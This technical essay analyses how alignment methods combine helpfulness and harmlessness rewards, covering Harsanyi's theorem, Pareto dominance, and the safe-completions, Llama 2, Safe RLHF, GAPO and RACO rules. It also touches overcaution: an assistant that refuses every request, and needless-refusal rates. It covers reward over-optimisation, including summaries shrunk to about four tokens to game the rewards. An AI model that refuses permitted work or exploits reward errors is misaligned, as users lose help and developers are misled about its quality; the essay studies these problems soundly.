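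A developer can apply a combining rule to each turn of a conversation or to the whole conversation. Roijers and colleagues show the difference with two steps that score (0, 3) and (3, 0). Under their version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, with a target of (3, 3) and equal weights, the total of (3, 3) is exactly on target and scores 0. Scoring the steps separately and adding the results gives −3.03. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring each step when the combination of scores at that step matters in itself, for example when it is dangerous. Scoring the complete outcome is better when later steps can make up for earlier ones.

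### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem, from his *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), already gave a reason to keep the weights fixed. It also explains why the weighted sum is special. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets it out in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy also produces a lottery, since it gives each possible response with some probability. With criteria in place of people, the theorem rests on two assumptions:

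1. *Expected utility.* The overall score of a policy is the average of a score given to each response.
2. *Respect for unanimity.* Two policies with the same value vector have the same overall score, and a policy that dominates another has a higher one.

The only scores that satisfy both are weighted sums of the criteria, plus a constant.

To see why, note that by the second assumption, the overall score depends only on the value vector, so we can write it as $F(v)$. Now mix two policies with value vectors $v$ and $v'$, following one with probability $\lambda$ and the other otherwise. The mixture's value vector is $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v'$. By the first assumption, its overall score is the same mixture of the two scores, so

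$$F\big(\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v'\big) = \lambda F(v) + (1-\lambda)F(v')$$

Along any line between two attainable value vectors, $F$ therefore changes at a constant rate. This means that

$$F(v) = \sum_i w_i v_i + c$$

If each criterion can rise while the others stay fixed, the second assumption also makes every weight positive.

The product rule cannot satisfy both expected utility and unanimity. If we multiply the scores for each response and then average the products, the rule satisfies expected utility but can favour dominated policies. Multiplying each policy's average scores instead respects unanimity but violates expected utility. For example, a policy that always scores (6, 0.5) has a product of 3, and so does one that always scores (0.5, 6). Under expected utility, a coin toss between the two should therefore also be worth 3, but its average scores are (3.25, 3.25), which have a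 product of 10.56.

The theorem is about how a rule ranks all possible policies. A nonlinear rule applied to each response must violate unanimity somewhere in that ranking, but it may still choose an admissible policy from those available. The theorem also assumes that the same probabilities apply to all the criteria. Pitis notes that the theorem fails when the probabilities differ, as in Critch's example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about the colour of a cake.

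AI alignment researchers have also used the theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this use on practical, political and foundational grounds. Many objections to adding up different people's preferences do not apply when one developer is combining two criteria. But the developer may still reject the rule that a policy better on both criteria is better overall, if "better" on a criterion means having a higher average score.

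### Should caution on one prompt offset harm on another?

A developer might defend the balanced policy by saying that an unusually cautious answer to one user does not make up for a harmful answer to another. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes a similar point about medical treatment plans that weigh a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average across patients, so it is appropriate to apply the rule to individual outcomes.

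This is a good reason to reject the raw averages, but it does not refute Harsanyi's theorem. It means that the scores do not measure what the developer cares about. Suppose that raising a score from 0.5 to 2 is worth more than raising it from 2 to 6. Taking logarithms captures this, because the first change is then worth 1.39 and the second 1.10. The comparison between the two policies reverses:

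| Policy | Average scores | Average logarithms of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (2, 2) | (0.69, 0.69) |
| Lopsided | (3.25, 3.25) | (0.55, 0.55) |

The balanced policy strictly dominates the lopsided one when the scores are compared by their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the product rule and the sum of logarithms select the same response on any single prompt. If the policy can choose freely on each prompt, applying the product rule to each response therefore gives a policy that is admissible on the average logarithms. The same is true of any reward that adds up increasing functions of the separate scores, because it is a weighted sum of the transformed scores and the policy that maximises it is admissible on them.

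The choice between the two policies therefore depends on what the harmlessness score measures. If it measures the expected number of people an answer will hurt, the total matters, and the balanced policy hurts more people while helping less. But if a score of 0.5 means a disaster and 2 means a minor lapse, the original scale understates the difference between them, and average scores are a poor guide to which policy is better.

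One can also compare policies without choosing a scale. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) describes a form of dominance that compares whole distributions of outcomes using cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that the scores fall at or below given levels. In the example, the lopsided policy is more likely to score 1 or less on harmlessness, but the balanced policy is more likely to score 2 or less on both criteria at once. Neither distribution is better throughout, so neither policy dominates the other in this sense.

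### Log-sigmoid sums

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, object to weighted sums because a response can make up for poor performance on one property with strong performance on another. They want responses that are good on every property at once. They call a response good on criterion $i$ if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they use the reward

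$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the response beats the reference on criterion $i$. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different criteria are independent given the prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion.

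Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one whose chances are 45% and 99%. Each response's two Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, so an equally weighted sum ranks the responses equally. The chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second, so the log-sigmoid sum ranks the first higher.

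The rule is strictly increasing, so it never scores a dominated response above the one that dominates it. But it is nonlinear and applies to each response separately, so it can still lead to a dominated policy. If the numbers in the two-prompt example are leads over the reference response, each balanced response scores −0.25 and each lopsided one −0.48. Training therefore favors the balanced responses, and the policy again averages (2, 2) although (3.25, 3.25) is available. However, Wang and colleagues set out to improve the chance that a response is good on both criteria, and that chance is 78% for each balanced response, compared with 62% for each lopsided one.

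The slope of the log-sigmoid function gives the implicit weight on each criterion. A small rise in the score on criterion $i$ increases the reward by that rise times $1-\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, the probability that the response would lose to the reference. This weight is 0.88 for a response that trails the reference by 2 points and 0.12 for one that leads by 2. Training therefore improves weak responses more than it raises scores that are already high. This also limits the damage from errors in the reward model, which are more likely at extreme scores.

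Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters for each criterion and used both to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For comparison, they tried weighted sums with nine weights and reported the best. They then scored the responses with a larger reward model, counting a response as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

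The log-sigmoid sum won more often, and its lead was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model. It also did better without training the policy, when the team drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. This suggests that the rule itself helps, apart from any effect on optimisation. But counting wins on both criteria favours a rule designed to produce them. The comparison does not show whether either method gave a policy with higher *average* scores on both criteria.

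The developer still has to choose a reference for each criterion, which works like choosing weights. A lower reference for one criterion makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. When training the policy, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, after finding that a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best for the weighted sum.

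### The safe-completions reward

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the reward for response $i$ as

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example with a well-reasoned refusal that suggests safe alternatives.

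The product of the two scores is strictly increasing when both are positive, but it is zero whenever either score is zero. A detailed guide to building a weapon gets no reward if its safety score is 0, and a refusal gets none if its helpfulness score is 0. The refusal may dominate a response that is both useless and unsafe, but the two still tie. Such ties matter less if the helpfulness score counts indirect help. As long as the model can produce a refusal with some value to the user, that refusal earns a positive reward and beats every response with a reward of zero.

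The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness within safety constraints, but the formula allows trade-offs between the two. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, while a fully compliant response with a helpfulness score of 0.4 receives only 0.4. A true constraint on each response would reject the one with the borderline safety score.

OpenAI multiplies the two scores for each response, so the policy that maximises this reward can be strictly dominated on average scores. Suppose one prompt allows responses scoring (0.6, 0.6) or (1, 0.3), and an equally common prompt allows (0.6, 0.6) or (0.3, 1). The first response has the higher reward on both prompts, 0.36 against 0.30, so the policy averages 0.6 on each criterion. Choosing the other response on both prompts would average 0.65 on each. A developer who regards a safety score of 0.3 as close to a serious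 violation would probably accept the lower averages.

### The Llama 2 rule

An older rule does worse, because it can prefer a response to one that is better on both criteria. Meta trained its 2023 chat model with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1. *Llama 2* (2023) combines them as follows:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt or } r_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

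Meta then converted the result to an unbounded scale with the logit function, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, and standardised it. Neither step changes which of two responses in a batch scores higher.

Here are two responses to a prompt without a safety tag:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Worse | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The better response is just safe enough that the rule switches to using that response's helpfulness score, which is lower than the other response's safety score. The rule's output can therefore fall when both scores rise, so the rule fails even the weakest test. If these were the only two responses available, the policy with the highest reward would be strictly dominated.

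The reversal can happen only when the better response scores below 0.15 on helpfulness. Once the model can produce a response that scores above 0.15 on both criteria, that response gets a higher reward than any response below the safety limit. The problem would therefore more likely affect which poor responses the model learns from than which response training finally favors. Replacing $r_h$ with $0.15 + 0.85\,r_h$ on the second line of the formula corrects this. The better response then gets a reward of 0.19, and no response below the limit can get a higher reward than one above it.

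This correction does not deal with the fact that the rule ignores one criterion at a time. On a tagged prompt, a bare refusal ties with an equally safe and more useful answer. On other prompts, safety stops mattering once the score reaches 0.15. Suppose that a tagged prompt and an untagged prompt are equally common, with these options:

| Prompt | Chosen response (helpfulness, safety) | Alternative |
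|---|---|---|
| Tagged | (0.20, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.88) |
| Untagged | (0.90, 0.30) | (0.88, 0.90) |
| Average | (0.55, 0.60) | (0.89, 0.89) |

For a gain of 0.02 on each prompt, the rule gives up 0.70 of helpfulness on one and 0.60 of safety on the other.

The limit of 0.15 was also an imperfect filter. On Meta's own safety test, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the rule would have scored those missed responses on helpfulness alone.

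### Rules and guarantees

The guarantees in this table assume exact maximisation without a KL penalty. They concern dominance on average scores, and the last column also assumes that the policy can choose freely on each prompt.

| Rule | Applied to averages | Applied to each response |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, positive weights | Admissible | Admissible |
| Worst criterion | Weakly admissible | Can be strictly dominated |
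| Worst criterion, lexicographic | Admissible | Can be strictly dominated |
| Tchebycheff, positive weights | Weakly admissible | Can be strictly dominated |
| Tchebycheff with a small added sum | Admissible | Can be strictly dominated |
| Product of non-negative scores, including safe completions | Admissible if some policy scores above zero on every criterion | Can be strictly dominated |
| Strict priority | Admissible | Admissible |
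| Helpfulness under a harmlessness limit | Weakly admissible, or admissible if harmlessness breaks ties | Can be strictly dominated by a policy that breaks the limit on some responses |
| Log-sigmoid sum (Wang and colleagues) | Admissible | Can be strictly dominated, but admissible on the transformed scores |
| *Llama 2* rule | Can be strictly dominated | Can be strictly dominated, even with only two responses |

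## Why do assistants trained on weighted rewards lose to rivals on both criteria?

Papers often report a method that beats weighted-sum training on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that exactly maximises a positively weighted sum of scores cannot lose to an available rival on every one of those scores, so such a result means that one of the conditions of this theorem was not met. In the best-known experiments, the most likely causes are stopping training short of the maximum and evaluating the models with different scores from those used in training.

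### Possible causes of a gap

Training runs often last only a few hundred steps, and a rival method may get closer to the maximum in that time. If so, longer training with the weighted sum should narrow the gap. The two methods may also be trained with different KL penalties, which leaves one freer to move away from the starting model. Researchers can check this by comparing the methods at the same KL divergence from that model.

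Third, researchers may train on reward models but use a different judge, such as GPT-4, to compare the results. If so, the rival's lead should disappear when the training reward models score both assistants. Finally, the rival may have more data, a larger network or an extra step at deployment, in which case it lies outside the set of policies that the theorem covers.

### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

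An early and influential comparison comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The team fitted a reward model $R$ to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model $C$ to the harmlessness judgements, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It alternates between updating the policy to increase $R - \lambda C$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

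"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compares its method with training on $R - \nu C$, where $R$ scores helpfulness and $C$ scores harmfulness. Both methods started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the comparison used seven fixed values of $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the trained models against Alpaca-7B. The three largest weights improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and the two smallest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the improvements were still smaller than with Safe RLHF.

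The constraint itself cannot explain why an assistant trained on weighted rewards loses on both criteria. If training settles, $\lambda$ stops changing, and the final policy maximises $R - \lambda C$ for that value. A run with that value as a fixed weight from the start would have the same objective, so with exact optimisation neither policy could strictly dominate the other. Training with the final $\lambda$ as a fixed weight would directly test whether adjusting $\lambda$ during training helps the optimiser.

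Different KL penalties could explain only part of the gap. Safe RLHF divides its objective by $1+\lambda$ and in effect maximises

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

If the fixed-weight runs subtracted an ordinary penalty of $0.1\,\mathrm{KL}$ from $R - \nu C$, dividing by $1+\nu$ gives an effective penalty of $0.1/(1+\nu)$. For $\nu = 100$ that is 0.001, so the penalty for moving away from Alpaca-7B would have been 50 times smaller than under Safe RLHF. But for $\nu = 1$ it is 0.05, the same as for Safe RLHF, and that run still did worse. The remaining explanations are incomplete optimisation and a difference between GPT-4's judgements and the scores of the two trained models, and GPT-4 win rates cannot distinguish between them.

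Dai and colleagues also ran three successive rounds of Safe RLHF. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses). But each round added new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harm, so the gains over Alpaca-7B are not evidence against weighted sums.

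### Why gradient methods can stop at a dominated policy

A gradient method changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, so it responds only to improvements near the current parameters. A policy is *Pareto stationary* if no direction of change raises every criterion at first order, which means that no vector $d$ satisfies

$$\nabla V_i(\theta) \cdot d > 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

An equivalent condition is that some non-negative weights, summing to 1, make the weighted sum of the gradients zero.

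If the parameters can move in every direction, every weakly admissible policy is Pareto stationary, because a direction that raised all the criteria would lead to a strictly better policy. But a Pareto stationary policy may not be weakly admissible. Suppose both criteria reach a low peak at one setting of the parameters and a higher peak at another. The policy at the low peak is Pareto stationary, even though the policy at the higher peak strictly dominates it.

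Training can also nearly stop before it reaches any peak. Suppose again that a prompt has a good response that scores 1 on both criteria and a bad response that scores 0, and that a single parameter $\theta$ gives the good response the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected score on each criterion is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, so training hardly changes a policy that is almost as bad as possible.

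Gradient training on a weighted sum stops where $\sum_i w_i \nabla V_i = 0$, which is a Pareto stationary point but not necessarily a maximum of the weighted sum. Two methods can therefore stop at different stationary points, one of which dominates the other.

### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Some methods try to improve every criterion at each step. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small step along the combined gradient raises every criterion with a positive weight by the same amount. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this holds back a criterion with much room to improve when another is already near its best. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length or by the square of its length, which makes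 criteria with larger gradients improve faster.

The abstract describes convergence towards a Pareto optimal solution, but the theorem guarantees only that GAPO's update direction improves every criterion until the policy is Pareto stationary.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The same two models then scored the responses to test prompts:

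| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate Safe RLHF and MGDA here, but Safe RLHF had a different goal. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting its safety limit, so the weight on harmlessness fell quickly and training did little to improve harmlessness further.

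The model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 for helpfulness on prompts from HH-RLHF, which were not used for fine-tuning, while the GAPO models scored 12.56 and 12.87. A policy that maximised helpfulness on every prompt could not score lower for helpfulness than another model. Since this model had the highest helpfulness score on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the change of prompts probably explains much of the reversal.

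The direct comparison with weighted sums uses P-GAPO, a variant that scales each gradient to length 1 and adds the gradients using the user's weights. P-GAPO did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The reward models used in training also did the scoring, so a different judge cannot explain the result. Incomplete optimisation best explains it, unless the runs ended at different distances from the starting model.

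P-GAPO's results must also depend on when training stops. At a point on the Pareto front where the two gradients have opposite directions, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 leave a net push of 0.2 towards the first criterion. With exact gradients, the policy would keep moving until it reached a stationary point of that criterion alone. The balanced policies in the comparison therefore come from partway through this process. Training with both methods for longer, at equal divergence, would test whether P-GAPO keeps its lead.

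### Reward-free alignment

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model. The loss for each comparison falls as the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. With two criteria, the simplest approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with their method, RACO, in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*.

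RACO starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction that favours the criterion that would otherwise gain least. The correction's length is a fraction $c$ of the weighted gradient's length. RACO also caps each criterion's share in the correction at the user's weight for it, because an uncapped correction can push too far towards the less important criterion.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which RACO converges is both Pareto stationary and a stationary point of the weighted loss. RACO and the weighted baseline are therefore methods for finding the same points. The theorem does not imply that RACO converges faster, because its bound on the squared gradient for RACO is $1/(1-c^2)$ times the bound for plain weighted training. That factor is 1.19 for $c = 0.4$ and 2.78 for $c = 0.8$, two of the values used in the experiments.

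Any advantage therefore has to come from the path of training or from the evaluation. One experiment trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B to write summaries of Reddit posts that were both good and short. People judged which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the 92,858 training examples, the better summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, the baseline generally improved the criterion with the larger weight at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front across five sets of weights.

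The measure of success on each criterion was the average of

$$\sigma\big(\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

over 2,000 held-out pairs, where $y^+$ is the response preferred on that criterion. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, the two scores on a contradictory pair always add up to 1. No method can raise both on such pairs, so a joint gain has to come from pairs on which quality and conciseness agree. On those pairs the two losses are identical, and the weights make no difference. The baseline's failure to gain as much there suggests that its training was incomplete or carried over less well to new pairs. The measure also leaves out the reference model, so it is not quite the quantity that either method optimised.

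In a second experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and judge models scored the responses. RACO had the better Pareto front overall. But when harmlessness had a large weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than its rivals and much more helpful, so it did not dominate them. GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness first, preferred RACO in most comparisons, but in one RACO won only 43% of the time.

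These tests show that the capped correction works better than the uncapped one, but not why RACO beats training on the weighted loss. The obvious check is to train with both RACO and the weighted loss for longer, then compare the weighted loss each reaches.

### When one criterion falls as the weighted sum rises

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* examines runs in which some criteria improve while another gets worse. Its explanation starts from a single small training step. If $s$ is a response's weighted score, the step multiplies that response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. To first order, the average of criterion $m$ then changes by

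$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \eta \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The covariance is taken over the policy's responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. It is positive if responses with a high weighted score also tend to score well on criterion $m$.

Suppose helpfulness has a variance of 1, harmlessness has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. With equal weights, helpfulness changes by $0.5 \times (1 - 1.5) = -0.25$ per unit of step size and harmlessness by $0.5 \times (4 - 1.5) = 1.25$. The weighted sum rises by 0.5 while helpfulness falls, because harmlessness varies more and so determines which responses score highly.

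A falling criterion does not mean that the policy is dominated, since moving along the Pareto front also lowers one criterion. The main experiment trained three small models on mathematics problems with ten methods, including equal fixed weights. Accuracy fell substantially from its peak, while another criterion improved, in 19 of the 30 runs. These are the final scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs:

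| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 |

Neither policy dominates the other. The three scores add up to 2.03 in the first row and 2.32 in the second, so the equally weighted run did better on the objective it was trained on. Accuracy fell partly because, with equal weights, gains in the other scores outweighed the loss.

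The conciseness reward may have made the fall steeper. A response earned it by being shorter than the average response so far in training. As responses got shorter, that average dropped, so the standard became stricter. The theorem about weighted sums assumes fixed scores. Responses averaged 989 tokens before training and 113 at the end of the equally weighted runs.

The covariance law had mixed success in predicting which criteria would fall. In a test on following instructions, the covariance between a length-based helpfulness score and the weighted score was close to zero, and it was negative on 42% of prompts. The law would suggest no improvement in helpfulness, which fell by 0.04 while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19. But in the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the weighted score was negative on less than 1% of prompts.

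The paper attributes such mismatches to the fact that the law covers only one step, and also analyzes when training on the weighted score converges. Progress can stall if the model gives the best response very little probability, as in the example with a slope of 0.001. This would help explain why the outcome depended so much on the model. Most methods improved all three criteria on Qwen3-1.7B, but almost all methods lowered accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models. But the analysis gives only sufficient conditions for convergence, so it does not prove that stalling caused the losses.

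The paper's remedy, COVER, raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. Compared with fixed weights, COVER at the highest target raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. On easier problems, accuracy fell from 0.848 to 0.830 and conciseness rose from 0.884 to 0.932. In both cases, COVER traded one criterion for the other, so its policy did not dominate the one trained with fixed weights.

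### Choosing the best of several responses

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the theorem. It studies assistants that write $N$ responses and then select the one that scores best on a chosen criterion, a method called best-of-$N$ sampling.

They illustrate the idea with a problem in which each response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward is $1 - y^2$, which is highest at 0, and the other is $1 - (1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. The equally weighted sum is largest at $y = 0.5$. If the assistant will write two responses, however, the best policy spreads them evenly over the whole range. By symmetry, each policy's average is the same for both rewards:

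| Policy | One response | Best of two for the chosen reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

Although the weighted-sum policy wins when there is only one response, it loses when there are two to choose from, because its two responses are always the same.

Takakura and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. One set of models maximised the ordinary weighted sum, and the other maximised a weighted sum of the scores after best-of-four selection. The team set a target KL divergence of 0.1 for every model and evaluated the responses with larger reward models than those used in training. The new method did not outperform the weighted sum without selection, as expected from the theorem, but it had the better Pareto front with best-of-four selection.

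To test this explanation, Mistral 7B was trained with two rewards, one favouring responses of 50 tokens and the other responses of 150. Training on the weighted sum produced only medium-length responses, whereas the new method produced both short and long ones, so the selection step had both kinds to choose from.

The helpfulness score comes from selecting the most helpful of four responses, and the harmlessness score from selecting the most harmless, so a single response might not achieve both. The result with selection therefore does not show that one policy dominates another in the usual sense. The advantage is real if the system knows which criterion matters for a request, but it comes from a larger set of options, not from a flaw in the weighted sum.

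### When the learned criteria are wrong

All these comparisons rely on scores that only approximate helpfulness and harmlessness. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be a policy's true average on criterion $i$ and $\hat V_i(\pi)$ its average according to the reward model. Suppose the two differ by at most $e$ for every criterion and every available policy. If $\pi^*$ maximises a positively weighted sum of the $\hat V_i$, no available policy beats it by more than $2e$ on every $V_i$.

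To prove this, suppose that a rival $\pi'$ did. Then for every $i$,

$$\hat V_i(\pi') \geq V_i(\pi') - e > V_i(\pi^*) + e \geq \hat V_i(\pi^*)$$

So $\pi'$ would score higher on every learned criterion and therefore have a larger weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$ as the maximiser. If the optimisation falls short of the maximum, the shortfall adds to the $2e$ (with weights that sum to 1).

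The limit cannot be lower in general. If $e$ is 5, an assistant that truly scores 50 on both criteria and a rival that truly scores 60 on both may all appear to score 55. Because the two tie on the learned criteria, training may return the first, even though the rival's true scores are 10 points higher on both.

### How over-optimisation makes the errors large

Even if the reward model's errors on typical responses are small, $e$ can be large, because it has to cover every policy that training could choose. Suppose 10,000 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will on average be overrated by about 3.9 points. Policy optimisation likewise selects responses that the reward model overrates, which is called *over-optimisation*.

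The KL divergence limits how far this can go. If the errors on the reference model's responses to each prompt are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at divergence $D$ has an average error of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the worst-case limit is 0.22 at a divergence of 0.1, which Takakura and colleagues used, and 7.1 at a divergence of 100, which Anthropic's 2022 runs typically stayed below. The worst-case guarantee against a rival within the same limit weakens from 0.45 points to 14 points.

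In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As policies moved away from the starting model, their scores from the large model rose and then fell, even as their scores from the smaller models kept rising. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied combinations of rewards and found that the point at which a higher score stops being useful depends on how the rewards are correlated, so developers cannot safely find it for each reward separately.

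In a recent summarisation test, the interference study trained a model on the equally weighted sum of three simple rewards. The first measured how much of a reference summary the model's summary covered, the second measured how much of the model's summary appeared in the reference, and the third favoured short summaries. Training shortened the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while the second score, meant to measure faithfulness, rose. A few words that are likely to appear in the reference can score well on that measure without telling the reader much.

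Models with similar scores on the training rewards can also differ in quality. Li and colleagues' two versions of GAPO had similar average scores on the reward and cost models. But when GPT-4o compared their responses with the starting model's, the version that divided each gradient by its length did significantly better than the other. A gap in training scores is therefore good evidence about optimisation but weaker evidence about which assistant people should prefer.

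### Developers' claims of joint improvement

AI companies have reported joint improvements too, usually after changing much more than how they combine rewards. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human harmlessness comparisons with judgements by a model that followed written principles. The resulting assistants were less evasive, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human feedback alone. Anthropic still trained one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so better comparison data is the most likely cause. This fits the company's earlier finding that its harmlessness data contained few examples of good replies to harmful requests.

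In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI reported that training its reasoning models to recall and think through a written safety policy before answering made them better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that they also refused fewer harmless requests. Reasoning about a request before answering may give a model ways of responding that it would otherwise lack. OpenAI's later gains from safe-completion training came with a different reward. The controlled experiments are better evidence of that reward's effect than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differ in more than the reward.

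These results are consistent with the theorem, because in each case the rival had different data, a different reward or a larger set of policies. They suggest that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in early assistants was partly avoidable, and that developers may gain more from improving the data or reward, or enlarging the set of policies, than from adjusting the reward weights.

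System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often list both harmful compliance (how often a model helps with requests it should refuse) and needless refusal (how often it refuses harmless requests). A model that lowers both rates dominates its predecessor on those tests. But when the rates are close to zero, a small test cannot establish this. If two models each needlessly refuse 0.2% of harmless requests, a test with 1,000 prompts will find about two refusals per model, so a result of one against three could easily be chance. Harder prompts, such as dangerous-sounding but harmless questions and persistent attempts to obtain harmful help, make it easier to tell whether a new model is better on both criteria.

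## Is avoiding dominated policies enough?

Avoiding dominated policies is not enough. A developer seldom loses anything by rejecting them, but doing so does little to determine which policy to choose. An undominated assistant can be useless or dangerous, and the test excludes fewer policies as the number of criteria grows. In some cases, a developer could also reasonably keep a dominated policy.

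An assistant that refuses every request might score 0 on helpfulness and 100 on harmlessness. If every rival scores below 100 on harmlessness, none dominates it, not even one that scores 95 on helpfulness and 99.9 on harmlessness. It becomes dominated once some policy matches its 100 and gives even one useful answer, such as the sum of two numbers. That may never happen if the harmlessness score comes from a classifier that takes a fraction of a point off almost any real answer.

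Asking which weights would justify a policy is more informative than asking whether it is dominated. The refuser gains 0.1 points of harmlessness over its rival and gives up 95 points of helpfulness, so it has the larger weighted sum only if harmlessness counts more than 950 times as much as helpfulness, a weighting few developers would accept.

### How many candidates stay undominated

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates whose scores on each criterion are independent random numbers without ties. With two criteria, we can sort the candidates from most to least helpful. The candidate in place $j$ is undominated only if it is more harmless than all those ahead of it, which happens with probability $1/j$. The expected number of undominated candidates is therefore $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}$, or about 7.5.

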